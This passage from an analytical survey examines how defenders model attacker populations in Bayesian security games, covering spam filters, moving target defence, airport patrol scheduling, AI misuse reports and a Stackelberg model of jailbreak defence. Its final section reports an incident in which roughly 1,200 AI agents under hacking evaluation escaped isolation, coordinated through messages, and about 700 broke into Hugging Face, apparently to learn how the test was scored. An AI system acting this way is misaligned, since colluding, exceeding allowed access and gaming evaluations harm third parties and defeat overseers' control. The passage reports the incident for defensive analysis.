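With these costs, the spammer's best change moves the score a fraction c‖w‖²/(1 + c‖w‖²) of the way to the target. Suppose ‖w‖² = 1, the original score is 0.9 and the target is 0. A spammer with c = 0.1 lowers the score to 0.82, and one with c = 1.9 lowers it to 0.31. If the two are equally common, the average score is 0.56. A designer who plans for the average spammer, with c = 1, expects a score of 0.45 and so overestimates how far attacks lower the score on average. The error is small if all spammers have similar values of c.

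In a Bayesian equilibrium, the filter minimises the designer's expected loss given how each possible spammer responds, and each spammer responds in the way that is best for them against that filter. Neither side commits first, unlike in a Stackelberg game. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium is hard to compute because it includes a separate response for every possible set of weights. Guo and colleagues express it as a variational inequality:

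⟨u − u*, T(u*)⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed u

Here u* contains the filter's weights and all the spammer's responses, and T contains the gradient of each side's cost with respect to its own choices. The inequality means that neither side can lower its cost by taking a small step away from u*. If the costs are convex, u* is therefore an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues used this form to find conditions under which an equilibrium exists and is unique for a wider range of costs than the squared costs Großhans and colleagues had covered.

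Their experiment used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, computed an equilibrium for each set, and repeated this ten times. They took the filter from the training equilibrium and the spammer's responses from the test equilibrium, with cost weights drawn at random from the prior. They compared four filters:

- their own, which they trained on random draws of the cost weights;
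- one computed with the 2013 algorithm;
- a Nash filter, which assumes that the cost weights equal their prior mean;
- ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights and ignores the spammer.

Their own filter had the lowest prediction error. The Nash filter and ridge regression did fairly well when the prior was narrow and badly when it was wide, as one would expect from the example with two spammers.

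However, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the prior. Guo and colleagues computed the Nash filter with the 2013 algorithm, which approximates the spammer's response, so their own filter had a better solver as well as a prior. The comparison also includes no minimax filter, although part of their argument for using a prior is that minimax is too pessimistic. Finally, the spammer in the test responds to the filter from the test equilibrium, which is similar but not identical to the filter being tested. A spammer who can study the actual filter first could cause more errors.

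### Web applications that change configuration

Attackers often study a system before they attack it. In moving target defence, the defender keeps switching the system between configurations at random, so that what an attacker has learned may no longer apply. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, built a web application in four versions, using either Python or PHP as the language and either MySQL or PostgreSQL as the database. They assumed three types of attacker:

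| Type | Skills, from 0 to 10 | Probability | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (unskilled) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 15% | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 35% | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 50% | 48 |

The attacks came from January 2013 to August 2016 entries in a public database of software vulnerabilities. Each attacker type can use an attack if it knows the affected technology and its skill is at least the attack's exploitability score. Sengupta and colleagues treat a higher score as a harder attack, but two of the three factors in their formula rise as an attack gets easier. If they didn't reverse the scores, the least skilled attackers were assigned some of the hardest attacks.

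When an attack works against the version that is running, the defender loses points equal to the attack's impact score, which is between 0 and 10. The attacker gains a score that combines impact with ease, so it may prefer an easy attack to a more damaging one. If the attack doesn't work, both sides get 0. Attackers can also choose not to attack.

A defender who switches between all four versions with equal probability loses 5 on average. With the best plan in the Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender loses 3.25. This plan uses only the two PostgreSQL versions, half the time each, because the most damaging attacks work against MySQL. Its expected switching cost is also lower, at 1 per decision compared with 4.25 for the uniform plan, because it never changes the database. The administrators' scale assigns 2 to changing the language and at least 5 to changing the database.

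The model can also help a defender decide what to repair. Sengupta and colleagues removed each of the 287 vulnerabilities in turn and re-solved the game each time. The most valuable repair was to the vulnerability that both script kiddies and mainstream hackers exploit under the best plan. Counting switching costs at a weight of 0.2, it reduced the defender's loss from 3.45 to about 2.4. Repairing the best pair reduced it to about 2.0, but finding that pair took seven hours because the program had to check 41,041 pairs.

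### When the attacker probabilities are wrong

Guo and colleagues drew the spammers in their test from the same prior they had used to train the filter. A defence planned for a prior has an advantage against attackers drawn from it, so this kind of test can measure how much a correct prior helps, but not how much worse the defence performs when the prior is wrong.

A human expert has to supply the probabilities and may misjudge them, so Sengupta and colleagues tested wrong priors. They kept the plan for the assumed prior and varied the true one. For each attacker type, they raised and lowered the true probability in steps of 10% of its assumed value, up to 100% in each direction, and scaled the other two probabilities in proportion. For example, doubling the script kiddies from 15% to 30% reduces database hackers to 29% and mainstream hackers to 41%.

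This gave 60 wrong priors. For each one, they calculated the defender's extra loss compared with the best plan for the true prior, then divided it by the best plan's loss. A value of 1 means the defender lost twice as much as with the best plan.

| Extra loss | Plan for the assumed prior | Uniform switching |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 60 priors | 0.061 | 0.88 |
| Maximum | 2.35 | 9 |

Misjudging the share of database hackers or mainstream hackers caused no extra loss. All the extra loss came from misjudging the share of script kiddies. It averaged 0.18 over the 20 priors that varied this share, and the plan did much worse than the best one when the expert had underestimated it. The most common type of attacker is therefore not necessarily the one whose probability matters most.

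The maximum of 2.35 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. No attack causes a loss above 10, so changing the share of script kiddies by 15 percentage points can change any plan's expected loss by at most 1.5. The assumed plan would then lose at most 4.75 and the best plan at least 1.75, so the extra loss would be at most about 1.7. The published figure may use a different scale or contain an error, so it isn't a reliable guide to how much loss a wrong prior can add.

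The test also covers only some of the possible mistakes. Because each change is relative to the assumed value, the true share of mainstream hackers ranges from 0 to 100%, but the share of script kiddies never exceeds 30%. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if most attackers belong to the type the plan handles worst. Nor does it cover any type the expert left off the list.

### Learning when to switch

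Under the 2016 plan, the probability of choosing each version doesn't depend on which version is running. In the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game of Sengupta and Kambhampati, the running version is the state of the game, so the defender can account for the penalty for switching from it. The defender learns a policy by trial and error in a simulator that draws an attacker each round from the 2016 prior over attackers.

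They ran six trials. The learned policy beat uniform switching in all four states. It also beat the 2016 plan in both states that plan uses, earning a reward close to the maximum of zero.

Another learning program adjusted its policy to past rewards without predicting how attackers would respond. It did worse than uniform switching in one state. Whenever it moved towards a promising version, the attackers changed their attack and made that version a bad choice. Both programs used the same attacker probabilities, so the difference between their results shows the value of modelling the attackers' responses rather than the value of the prior.

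Sengupta and Kambhampati recommend that a defender who can learn from real attackers update the probabilities after each encounter, but they consider this nearly impossible in computer security because the learning methods need too many encounters. Their defender therefore trains against simulated attackers, and they don't test what happens if the real mix of attackers differs from the simulated one.

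### Switching between neural networks

A defender can also switch between image classifiers. In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) designed a system for cameras and other small devices that can't run a large network. They trained one large network adversarially, then used it to train six small ones. While training the small networks, they penalised similarity between their gradients, so that an attack on one would be less likely to work on the others. A scheduler then picks one of the six at random for each image.

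Each user in the game is either a legitimate user, who submits ordinary images and wants the right answer, or an attacker, who submits altered images and wants a wrong one. Attackers can't inspect the six networks, so they prepare their images on one of five substitute networks of their own. The prior is the share of users who are attackers.

The table shows each network's accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks that use the most damaging substitute. The last column gives the scheduler's plan if every user is an attacker. The bottom row combines the published figures in the proportions given in the last column.

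| Network | Clean images | Worst PGD attack | Probability in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-1.0 | 68.9% | 25.9% | 0.12 |
| MobileNetV2-0.75 | 67.9% | 30.1% | 0.15 |
| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 65.0% | 27.2% | 0.19 |
| ShuffleNetV2-1.0 | 66.4% | 18.6% | 0.09 |
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 62.0% | 28.8% | 0.14 |
| SqueezeNet-1.1 | 63.5% | 31.1% | 0.31 |
| Random choice | 65.1% | 40.6% | – |

Choosing a network at random is 9.5 points better under attack than using the best single network, because no substitute works well against all six networks. If there are no attackers, the scheduler always uses MobileNetV2-1.0, which is the most accurate on clean images.

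Qian and colleagues always tested with the same share of altered images that the scheduler assumed, but we can work out the effect of a wrong assumption from their figures. If a defender expects only attackers and meets only legitimate users, accuracy falls by 3.8 points, from 68.9% to 65.1%, while the opposite mistake lowers it by almost 15 points, from 40.6% to 25.9%. The plan that expects only attackers, which is to choose at random, is therefore the better of the two whenever attackers make up more than about 21% of users. A defender who can't estimate the share well should probably overestimate it, unless attackers are known to be very rare.

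Qian and colleagues report that their system is about 15 points more accurate than any single network, whatever the share of attackers. Their figures show that this can't be true when attackers are rare. With 10% PGD attackers, MobileNetV2-1.0 alone is right on 64.6% of images. Even a system that kept its accuracy on clean images and scored 57.1% under attack, the highest figure for any pairing of network and substitute, would be right on 67.8%, a gain of only 3.2 points.

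The differences between the networks matter more than the exact probabilities. Under PGD attack, the system classified 27.3% of images correctly with no penalty on similarity between the networks and 55.7% with the strongest penalty. An earlier system, MTDeep, used a similar game with networks of several different designs. According to Qian and colleagues, it reduced errors on altered images from MNIST and ImageNet while keeping accuracy on clean images high.

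Neither type in this game represents a particular attack method. Qian and colleagues tested PGD and three other attacks separately, so their results don't show how the scheduler would handle a mix of methods.

### Forecasting attacks without a shared prior

Rios Insua and colleagues forecast attacks without a shared prior, using a method called adversarial risk analysis. The method becomes harder to apply when the defender has private information. Suppose an attacker doesn't know which filter a company uses. The attacker's choice depends on a guess about the filter, so the company has to estimate that guess. If the attacker bases the guess on what the company is likely to expect, the company has to estimate that too, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop when the defender has no further information, and at that level they use a distribution that favours no particular answer. This makes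 the calculation possible, but the forecast may depend on where the defender stops.

They use a spam experiment to show why a defender needs such a forecast. They trained a naive Bayes filter on the Spambase dataset. This kind of filter combines the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. A simulated spammer then added one word that is common in legitimate email to each spam message. The filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. Its error rate on legitimate email didn't change, because the spammer had no reason to alter those messages.

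The defender considers which original messages could have produced the one that arrived. Suppose 40% of email is spam, and the word "meeting" appears in 30% of legitimate messages and 2% of unaltered spam. A filter that ignores the possibility of altered spam gives a message containing "meeting" a 4% chance of being spam. If simulations suggest that half of spammers would add the word, 51% of spam contains it and the chance rises to 53%. If only a tenth would add it, the chance is 21%. The defender no longer has to share a prior with the spammer, but the result still depends heavily on the defender's beliefs about spammers.

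### Attackers who don't match the defender's beliefs

In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that separates the defender's beliefs from the truth. The defender is an operator that manages many small energy sources, such as solar panels and batteries, as if they were one power plant. Attackers may send it false measurements or change the commands it sends to the devices.

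The operator makes small, secret changes to the devices' power output and checks whether the voltage changes as expected. If it doesn't, someone may have tampered with the system. Larger changes are easier to detect but put more stress on the equipment.

Each attacker's profile includes its aggressiveness, its stealth, the kind of attack, and when and how quickly the attack begins. The attack's strength is a(1 − s), where a is aggressiveness and s is stealth, both between 0 and 1. An attacker with a = 0.8 and s = 0.5 therefore uses 40% of the maximum strength. Attackers want to cause disruption while keeping their costs and chance of detection low.

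The operator starts with a belief about the attacker's profile and updates it after each episode, using the detector's output. In the simulation, the attacker's true profile is drawn from a separate distribution that the operator doesn't know, so the initial belief can be wrong. Algikar and colleagues report effective detection on two standard test networks, with 13 and 123 connection points. As the operator learned, the secret changes it used became about ten times smaller, and detection performance did not drop.

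Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the simulation suggests. It limits the expected gap between the operator's payoff and the payoff from the ideal defence to

L_θ √tr(Σ) + L²/λ

Here tr(Σ) measures how uncertain the operator is about the attacker's profile, and λ measures how closely the learned policy has to follow the game's recommendation. L_θ and L limit how sharply payoffs change with the attacker's profile and the operator's action. The gap appears to shrink as the operator becomes more certain, but the guarantee averages over profiles drawn from the operator's own belief. An operator who is sure that s is 0.2 when it is 0.8 has a small Σ and may still have a poor defence.

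The true attacker in the simulation always fits the operator's model. Its aggressiveness, stealth and timing may differ from what the operator expects, but those quantities are always enough to describe its attacks. Algikar and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks can be more complex, for example when an attacker coordinates several devices or tries to suppress the secret signal.

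## What field use shows about attacker populations

In a simulation, the experimenter decides which attackers exist and how often they appear. Defenders in the field have to estimate both, usually from a few past attacks and expert judgement. One well-documented attempt is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that began scheduling police work at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007.

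### Checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport

The airport handled 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and its police couldn't watch every road and terminal at once. Before ARMOR, a checkpoint that was active one day was inactive the next. As Pita, Jain and colleagues point out in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, this made the schedule predictable to anyone who watched it.

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the replacement, ARMOR. It chose which inbound roads would have vehicle checkpoints, and from November 2007 it also assigned dog teams to terminals. For each time slot, ARMOR built a Bayesian Stackelberg game from the number of checkpoints available, solved the game with DOBSS, and drew a schedule at random from the resulting probabilities.

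For example, suppose the police have two checkpoints for roads A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. A plausible plan covers A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and C has one 30% of the time, but an attacker can't be sure that any given road will be unguarded. Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint if they had specific intelligence, and ARMOR warned them if the change went strongly against its plan.

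### How the police supplied the types, payoffs and probabilities

The police and the researchers had to describe each attacker type before ARMOR could solve anything. The types differed in their ability to attack, their planning constraints and their money, and could represent smugglers, ordinary criminals or terrorists. The payoffs for each road depended on three things:

- the chance of catching the attacker at a checkpoint there, which falls as traffic increases;
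- the damage an attacker could do by using that road, since some roads lead to more valuable targets;
- the attacker's type, since a well-financed group could do far more damage than an amateur.

The game was not zero-sum, because an attacker might gain publicity even when caught.

The probabilities are the least documented part. Pita and colleagues assume that the police know them. They give an example with a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur, but don't explain how anyone arrived at the values ARMOR used. They call the number of attacker types secure information, although they report that the police required at least four for the dog patrols. Secrecy makes sense for an airport, but outsiders can't check the prior as a result.

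### What the evaluation of ARMOR tested

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform ones, which give every option the same probability. With one checkpoint and a 90% share of type 2 attackers, the police's expected payoff was −1.72 under ARMOR and −2.11 under the uniform schedule. The difference was larger for dog patrols. On one Friday, three teams scheduled by ARMOR had an expected payoff of 1.37, compared with −1.47 for six teams scheduled uniformly.

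As in Guo and colleagues' spam test, the comparison assumes that the model behind the defence is right. A uniform schedule is also a weak baseline, because it ignores the value of the targets. The comparison doesn't include a schedule that prepares for the worst attacker type, so it doesn't measure what the prior added.

In another test, with two attacker types and two checkpoints, the best schedule stayed the same as the prior probability of type 2 rose from 10% to 90%, probably because type 2 chose not to attack when there were two checkpoints. If a type stays away, its share changes how often attacks occur but not which roads the remaining attackers prefer. In Sengupta and colleagues' web application, misjudging the shares of two of the three attacker types similarly caused no extra loss. In such games, the list of types and their payoffs matters more than the exact probabilities.

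The field evidence is informal. The police were pleased with ARMOR, and officers made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. An airport police chief told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier and named ARMOR as one of the main reasons. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment, so ARMOR's schedule was not necessarily responsible for the arrests. Nobody knows how many arrests the old schedule would have produced over the same months.

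### Why a few attacks can't confirm a prior

Attacks on an airport are so rare that the police could learn little about the mix of attackers even from a complete record. Suppose they believe that 20% of attackers are well financed, and they catch and identify ten attackers. They would expect about two of the ten to be well financed. But if the true share were 40%, they would still have a 17% chance of finding two or fewer. Ten cases are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a correct prior from one that is wrong by a factor of two.

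The dangerous types are even harder to measure. If the police catch 30 attackers and none is well financed, the true share of well-financed attackers could still be almost 10%, because at that share there is about a 5% chance that all 30 would be amateurs. If a well-financed attack would do a hundred times as much damage as an amateur one, the difference between a 10% share and a 1% share could change the whole schedule.

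The arrests also leave out attackers who avoided the checkpoints or gave up, and it may be unclear which type an arrested person belongs to. A driver with a gun in the car might belong to any type on the list, or might have no plan to attack the airport.

### Ranges instead of exact payoffs

The payoffs are uncertain too. In *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2010) warned that the models for Los Angeles airport and the Federal Air Marshals Service relied on expert input and were significantly uncertain. For example, it is hard to predict how a terrorist weighs casualties against economic damage or media attention. The researchers therefore let experts give a range or a bell curve for each payoff instead of a single number, and they set out this approach in full in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011).

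The game then has infinitely many attacker types, one for every possible combination of payoffs. For any patrol plan, the probability that the attacker chooses a target is the probability that that target offers the highest expected payoff. The defender looks for the plan with the best result given those probabilities.

The guard game from the DOBSS discussion shows the effect. The defender loses 10 if target A is attacked while unguarded and 6 if target B is. Suppose the attacker values B at 6 and, as far as the defender knows, is equally likely to value A at anything from 2 to 10. The table compares three plans.

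| Plan | Time the guard spends at A | Loss the defender expects | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the average value, 6 | 50% | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Use the whole range | 58.5% | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Prepare for the worst attacker | 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

When a defender plans for the average attacker and expects everyone to choose B, the half of possible attackers who value A at more than 6 choose A instead, which raises the average loss by a third. Planning for the whole range of attackers avoids this mistake, though here it is only slightly better than planning for the worst case.

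An exact solution is out of reach for realistic games, so Kiekintveld and colleagues use approximations. One of them works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of imaginary attackers, with payoffs taken at random from the experts' ranges.
2. Start with no guards anywhere and find each attacker's preferred target.
3. For each target, work out how much the defender would gain from guarding it slightly more often, allowing for attackers who would switch to another target.
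4. Add that small amount of protection to the target with the largest gain, and repeat until no guards are left to assign.

The calculation is fast because each step changes the protection of only one target. The program stores each attacker's best and second-best targets, so it can calculate how much extra protection would make that attacker switch. Choosing the best small step each time doesn't guarantee the best overall plan, but Kiekintveld and colleagues report that their approximations gave much better plans than models restricted to a few attacker types.

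The method makes it easier for experts to express doubt, but they still have to supply the range. If the attacker in the guard game values A at 20, outside the range of 2 to 10 that the defender used, it attacks A and the defender loses 4.15 on average instead of the expected 3.63. A defender who used the worst-case plan still loses 3.75.

Experts can be wrong about more than payoffs, because an attacker may misjudge the patrols or fail to choose the best target. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe write in *Stop the Compartmentalization* that earlier robust methods dealt with uncertainty about payoffs, the attacker's rationality and the defender's strategy separately, although a defender often faces several at once.

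### What AI companies' misuse reports count

Companies that offer AI models to the public see far more attempted misuse than an airport sees attacks, so they might be better placed to estimate a prior. Some publish reports on the misuse they find. In *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI stated that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a series of cases, including one in which a criminal used the company's Claude model in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

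Networks, cases and victims are different units, and counting any of them doesn't give the number of attackers. One network might be a single person or a government department. Counting banned accounts wouldn't solve this, because it would repeatedly count anyone who opens a new account after each ban and miss anyone who is never caught.

Each company's own staff find the misuse, decide what it was for and choose which cases to publish. They have good reasons to choose new or serious cases, since the reports are meant to warn others. As a result, the share of published cases involving, say, computer intrusion is a poor guide to the share of attackers who attempt it.

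Even a company's complete internal records would include only the attackers it detects. Suppose a service has 900 fraudsters and 100 computer intruders among its users. If it detects half of the fraudsters but only 5% of the intruders, its records contain 450 fraudsters and 5 intruders. Intruders then make up about 1% of the records but 10% of the attackers.

The company could correct the figures if it knew its detection rates, by dividing each count by the rate for that type. The result is very sensitive to rates that are low and uncertain:

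| Assumed detection rate for intruders | Estimated number of intruders | Estimated share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5% |
| 5% | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 500 | 36% |

A company can estimate its detection rate by comparing two independent lists of intruders. If its own monitoring finds 60, outside organisations report 20, and 12 are on both lists, then monitoring caught 12 of the 20 reported by outsiders, or 60%. If the 60 it found are 60% of all intruders, that suggests a total of about 100. This total will be too low if the same careful intruders avoid both kinds of detection, which seems likely. Staff can also pose as attackers and see how often the monitoring catches them, but this only measures detection of methods the staff already know.

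The reports have one advantage over records of attack methods because they usually sort cases by purpose, such as fraud or computer intrusion, and purpose changes less than method. A defender would still need to know which methods each type of attacker can use and how much damage that type could do.

A company could probably use its internal records to estimate a rough range for the share of each common, easily detected type of attacker, and then choose a defence that works across that range. The published reports can't support even a rough range. They are more useful for listing the types, because one confirmed case is enough to show that a type exists.

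### Language-model defences with one attacker

Recent game models of language-model defence mostly don't specify who attacks. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation between a language model and someone attempting a jailbreak, that is, trying to get the model to produce something its safeguards should prevent. At each turn, the defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before choosing the next message.

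The model has one attacker. A jailbreak gains the attacker 1 and loses the defender 1, and otherwise both get nothing. The game is therefore zero-sum, as in adversarial training, and it has no attacker types or prior. This makes it closer to the union of threat models than to the game ARMOR solved, although it allows several turns.

With these payoffs, every jailbreak counts as equally bad. Suppose that 99% of people who attempt a jailbreak are just curious and cause a loss of 1 when they succeed, while 1% are criminals who cause a loss of 1,000. If both groups succeed equally often, the criminals cause about 91% of the damage. A defender who only counts jailbreaks could halve their number by stopping only curious people, which would barely reduce the harm.

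The payoffs also leave out ordinary users. The defender gets 0 for a safe answer and 0 for a refusal, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score. A prior over legitimate and malicious users, like the one Qian and colleagues used for an image classifier, would give the defender a reason to answer.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how much a company should spend on finding and repairing weaknesses. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks. In each round, testing has a probability of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works. If every repair succeeds and later updates never undo it, the probability that some attack still works after t rounds is at most

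N(1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none still works.

Testing takes far fewer rounds when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. If each round draws one of 100 attacks at random and repairs only that attack, repairing them all takes 519 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29.

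The guarantee is weaker when the list of attacks keeps growing, as it does when a company lets its model hold longer conversations or use more tools. Testing will still find and fix each attack eventually, but they may never all be fixed at once. A defender who trains against a union has the same problem if attackers keep adding to it.

In the game itself, the defender chooses a rate m of finding weaknesses before an attacker does, and a rate μ of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. An attacker gains v for each unit of time that a weakness stays usable, finds weaknesses at a rate r per unit of effort, and pays c per unit of effort. The attacker gives up when

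mμ ≥ vr/c

and otherwise breaks in with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)). With v = 4 and r = c = 1, a defender with m = μ = 2 deters the attacker completely. With m = μ = 1, the attacker succeeds half the time.

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the defender knows v, r and c, and describe the values they use as illustrative rather than fitted to data on real attacks. A prior would fit easily into this model. Suppose that 90% of attackers have v = 4 and 10% have v = 16. The average v is 5.2, so a defender who plans for the average attacker would choose rates with a product of 5.2 and expect no break-ins. Those rates deter the common type, but the rarer type succeeds 43% of the time. Deterring both types would require a product of 16. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the rarer type is, which the company would have to estimate from records like those described above.

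### An attacker missing from the list

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

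A prior built from records of human intruders would probably have omitted this attacker. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. A list of attacker types based on money, espionage or publicity would also leave out that goal.

An attacker's goal also affects which defences would work. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, fast repair discourages attackers because they gain only while a weakness stays usable. An attacker that wants one piece of information may need only brief access, so faster repair would do less to deter it.

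More data wouldn't correct the omission automatically. If a defender gives a type a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the defender observes later. The defender has to add the type by hand or set aside some probability from the start for attackers who aren't on the list. The defender doesn't know an unlisted attacker's payoffs but can assume the attacker will choose the target where an attack does the most damage.

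In the original guard game with 90% type 2 attackers, the plan based on the prior loses 2.1 on average but up to 7.5 against an unlisted attacker, compared with 3.75 for the worst-case plan. The plan based on the prior is therefore better if the probability of an unlisted attacker is below about 31%. This calculation assumes that the unlisted attacker can only choose between A and B. An attacker with a target that the defender hasn't considered could do more damage under either plan.
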